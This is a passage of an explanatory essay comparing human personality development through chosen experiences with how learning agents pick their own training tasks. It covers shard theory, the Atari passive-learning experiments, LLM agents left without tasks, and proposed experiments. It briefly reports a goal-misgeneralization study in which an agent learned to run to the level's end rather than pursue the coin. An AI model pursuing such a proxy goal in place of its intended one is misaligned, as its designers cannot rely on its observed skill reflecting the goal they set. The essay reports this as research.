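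Genetically identical animals can already differ at birth because of chance events during development and conditions inside the mother. Software allows a cleaner experiment because copies of an agent can start from exactly the same weights.

### What corresponds to what

Three parts of the human process have rough counterparts in a learning agent.

| In a person | In a learning agent | Main difference |
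|---|---|---|
| Inherited disposition | Starting weights and reward function | Training overwrites the weights, and copies usually share the same reward |
| Choice of surroundings | The selector of tasks or experiences | The selector is often a separate program |
| Changed traits | Changed weights, and the behaviour they produce | Experiments usually measure only success at tasks |

Inherited disposition is the hardest part of human niche-picking to match in an agent. Starting weights can differ between agents and influence their early choices, as genes can in people. But a person's DNA sequence stays the same for life, while training changes an agent's starting weights. The reward function usually stays the same, but if every copy of an agent has the same reward, it cannot explain why the copies turn out differently.

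Tucker-Drob and Briley describe evidence that genetic differences account for about 70 per cent of the variation in personality in early childhood, 50 per cent in late adolescence and 35 per cent in late adulthood, although the earliest figure may be too high because it relies on parents' ratings. However, genes make about the same contribution throughout life to the stability of personality over several years. One explanation is a genetic set point, a level to which a person tends to return after a temporary change.

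Most agents have no such set point. The nearest equivalent is the penalty that some language-model training imposes for moving away from the base model, but the usual form of this penalty did little to stop the narrowing that Nguyen and colleagues measured.

The comparison with human choice is also inexact. Roberts and colleagues point out that their selection effects combine several processes. People may seek out work that suits them, employers may prefer applicants with certain traits, and people who fit badly may leave or lose their jobs. Only the first is niche-picking, while an employer's preference is closer to the evocative form.

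People who take whatever work is available resemble an agent with a fixed curriculum. Ojaghi and colleagues chose the tasks for a simulated hand that learned to rotate a ball before it practised lifting, and those tasks left it with a lasting weakness. Woods and colleagues describe something similar in workers whose jobs changed them even though their personalities had not led them to those jobs. In both cases, experience that the learner did not choose had lasting effects.

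### Changes in skill and changes in values

A skill is something an agent can do, while a value here means something it tends to pursue when it could equally well do something else. Human personality scales include both. For instance, the scale for working hard also covers enjoying demanding projects. Some changes in the Dunedin study were close to changes in values, since people who were more involved in their jobs came to support traditional moral standards more.

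Denissen and colleagues cite a more direct example from a 1979 study by Mortimer and Lorence, in which the corresponsive principle applies to values. People who cared more about the external rewards of work, such as pay, had larger increases in income, and higher income was in turn associated with caring even more about those rewards.

Most experiments on self-chosen training cannot show a comparable change in what an agent values, because designers fix the reward and then measure how often the agent succeeds. A change in the agent's behaviour is not enough to show that its values have changed. If a robot trained on lifting and stacking chooses to lift, it may have come to favour lifting for its own sake, or it may be better at lifting and therefore expect more reward. A learning-progress agent moves from task to task even though the formula for its reward stays the same.

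In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner give a reason to expect skills and values to develop together. They argue that reward strengthens whatever processes in the brain led to it. A baby who tastes juice after reaching for it becomes more likely to reach for juice in similar situations. As the child learns to plan, this tendency can lead the child into situations that strengthen it further. Pope and Turner expect something similar in artificial agents trained by reinforcement. If they are right, an agent that keeps choosing to practice the same kind of task could be showing an early sign of a lasting preference for it.

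An experiment by Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues shows why an agent's skill is poor evidence that it has a particular value. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin. Its skill had carried over to the new levels, but it had not learned to pursue the coin. During training, an agent that pursued the coin would have had the same success rate as one that just ran to the end.

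These positions are compatible, because practice may create preferences, as Pope and Turner argue, even if we can't tell from a list of an agent's skills which preferences practice has created. In a better test, researchers would train two groups of agents to equal proficiency at two tasks, but give one group much more practice at the first task and the other group more at the second. They would then offer both tasks for the same reward and effort. If each group kept choosing the task it had practised more, current skill could not explain the difference.

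### Language models without a task

Language-model agents show preferences even when they have no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Stefan Szeider (2025) let six models from four companies run continuously without an assigned task. Each agent could store memories, and its own output prompted its next step. Over 18 runs, the agents followed three broad patterns. Some organized projects, some investigated how their own thinking worked, and others developed theories about their own nature. The pattern depended strongly on the model, and some models followed the same one in every run.

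Anthropic reported an even more consistent tendency in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When two copies of the model talked to each other without a set topic, they turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations. Many of these conversations then moved on to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor.

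These results address only the first condition for a true analogue to niche-picking, that an initial difference influences which experiences an agent chooses. Models with different earlier training repeatedly chose different activities. But the activities did not change the models' weights, so they could not have strengthened the dispositions behind those choices. A conversation between two copies of a model can reinforce itself for a while, because each reply becomes part of what the other copy reads next. That influence ends with the conversation unless the agent saves the text in memory or later trains on it.

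### Separating the choice from its effects

When an agent chooses a task and gets better at it, the practice might have improved any agent, or it might have worked because it suited the agent that chose it. A paired-learner experiment helps distinguish these explanations by giving one agent's experience to another.

Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney used Atari games to test how choosing actions affects an agent's learning in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They adapted a 1963 experiment in which one kitten walked around while a second rode in a basket that the first one moved. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten learned to guide its movements normally by sight. In the Atari version, an active agent played the game and learned from the results. A passive agent with the same design but different starting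 weights learned from the same data, in the same order, without choosing any actions.

The passive agent did far worse in most games. It could overestimate the value of an action but never got to try that action and find out. The active agent made such mistakes too, but it discovered them by playing. Ostrovski and colleagues also copied a partly trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's games. The copy often got worse, even though it started with the same skill and learned from a competent player. Giving a passive agent some experience of its own reduced the problem.

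This is good evidence that acting matters for learning, but it does not test the corresponsive principle. The agents did not begin with a known strength that might have steered their choices, and the researchers measured scores on one game at a time rather than the balance between several skills. The passive agent also lost both the choice of what to practise and the chance to correct its own mistakes.

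In a fuller test, one agent would share only its list of tasks with other agents. The first agent would start with a small lead on task A and choose its own practice. The others would receive the same tasks in the same order, but make their own attempts and learn from the results. Some of them would start with the same lead, some with no lead and some with a lead on task B. Another copy of the first agent would practise both tasks equally.

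The small model of practice from the first section shows what to look for. Suppose the starting lead is 0.20, a tenth of any lead fades each round, k is 1 and c is 0.1. The first agent then gives 70 per cent of its practice to A and 30 per cent to B, which adds 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.04 to its lead. The table shows the lead on A after one round, where a negative number means a lead on B.

| Lead on A at the start | Practice | Lead on A after one round |
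|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Its own choices | 0.22 |
| 0.20 | Equal practice | 0.18 |
| 0 | The first agent's tasks | 0.04 |
| −0.20 | The first agent's tasks | −0.14 |

Here, the agent's choices make its lead grow when it would otherwise shrink. But the same list of tasks moves every agent 0.04 toward A, whether or not the agent would have chosen it. If real agents behaved this way, the corresponsive pattern would come entirely from the choice of practice. If the list moved the first agent further toward A than the others, the fit between the agent and the tasks would also matter, which would support Roberts and colleagues' explanation that an experience has more effect on people whose dispositions it suits.

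Researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with the leads reversed, to see whether the agents' choices reversed too. They would need to end the experiment with a period of equal practice.

Researchers cannot give one person another person's career, so human studies rely on comparison groups. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* describes a study by Jackson and colleagues in which less agreeable school-leavers were more likely to enter the military. Five years after their service, those who had served were less agreeable than a control group. This fits the corresponsive principle, but the people who enlisted may have differed from the control group in ways the researchers did not measure. With artificial agents, researchers could rule that out by assigning the starting differences themselves.
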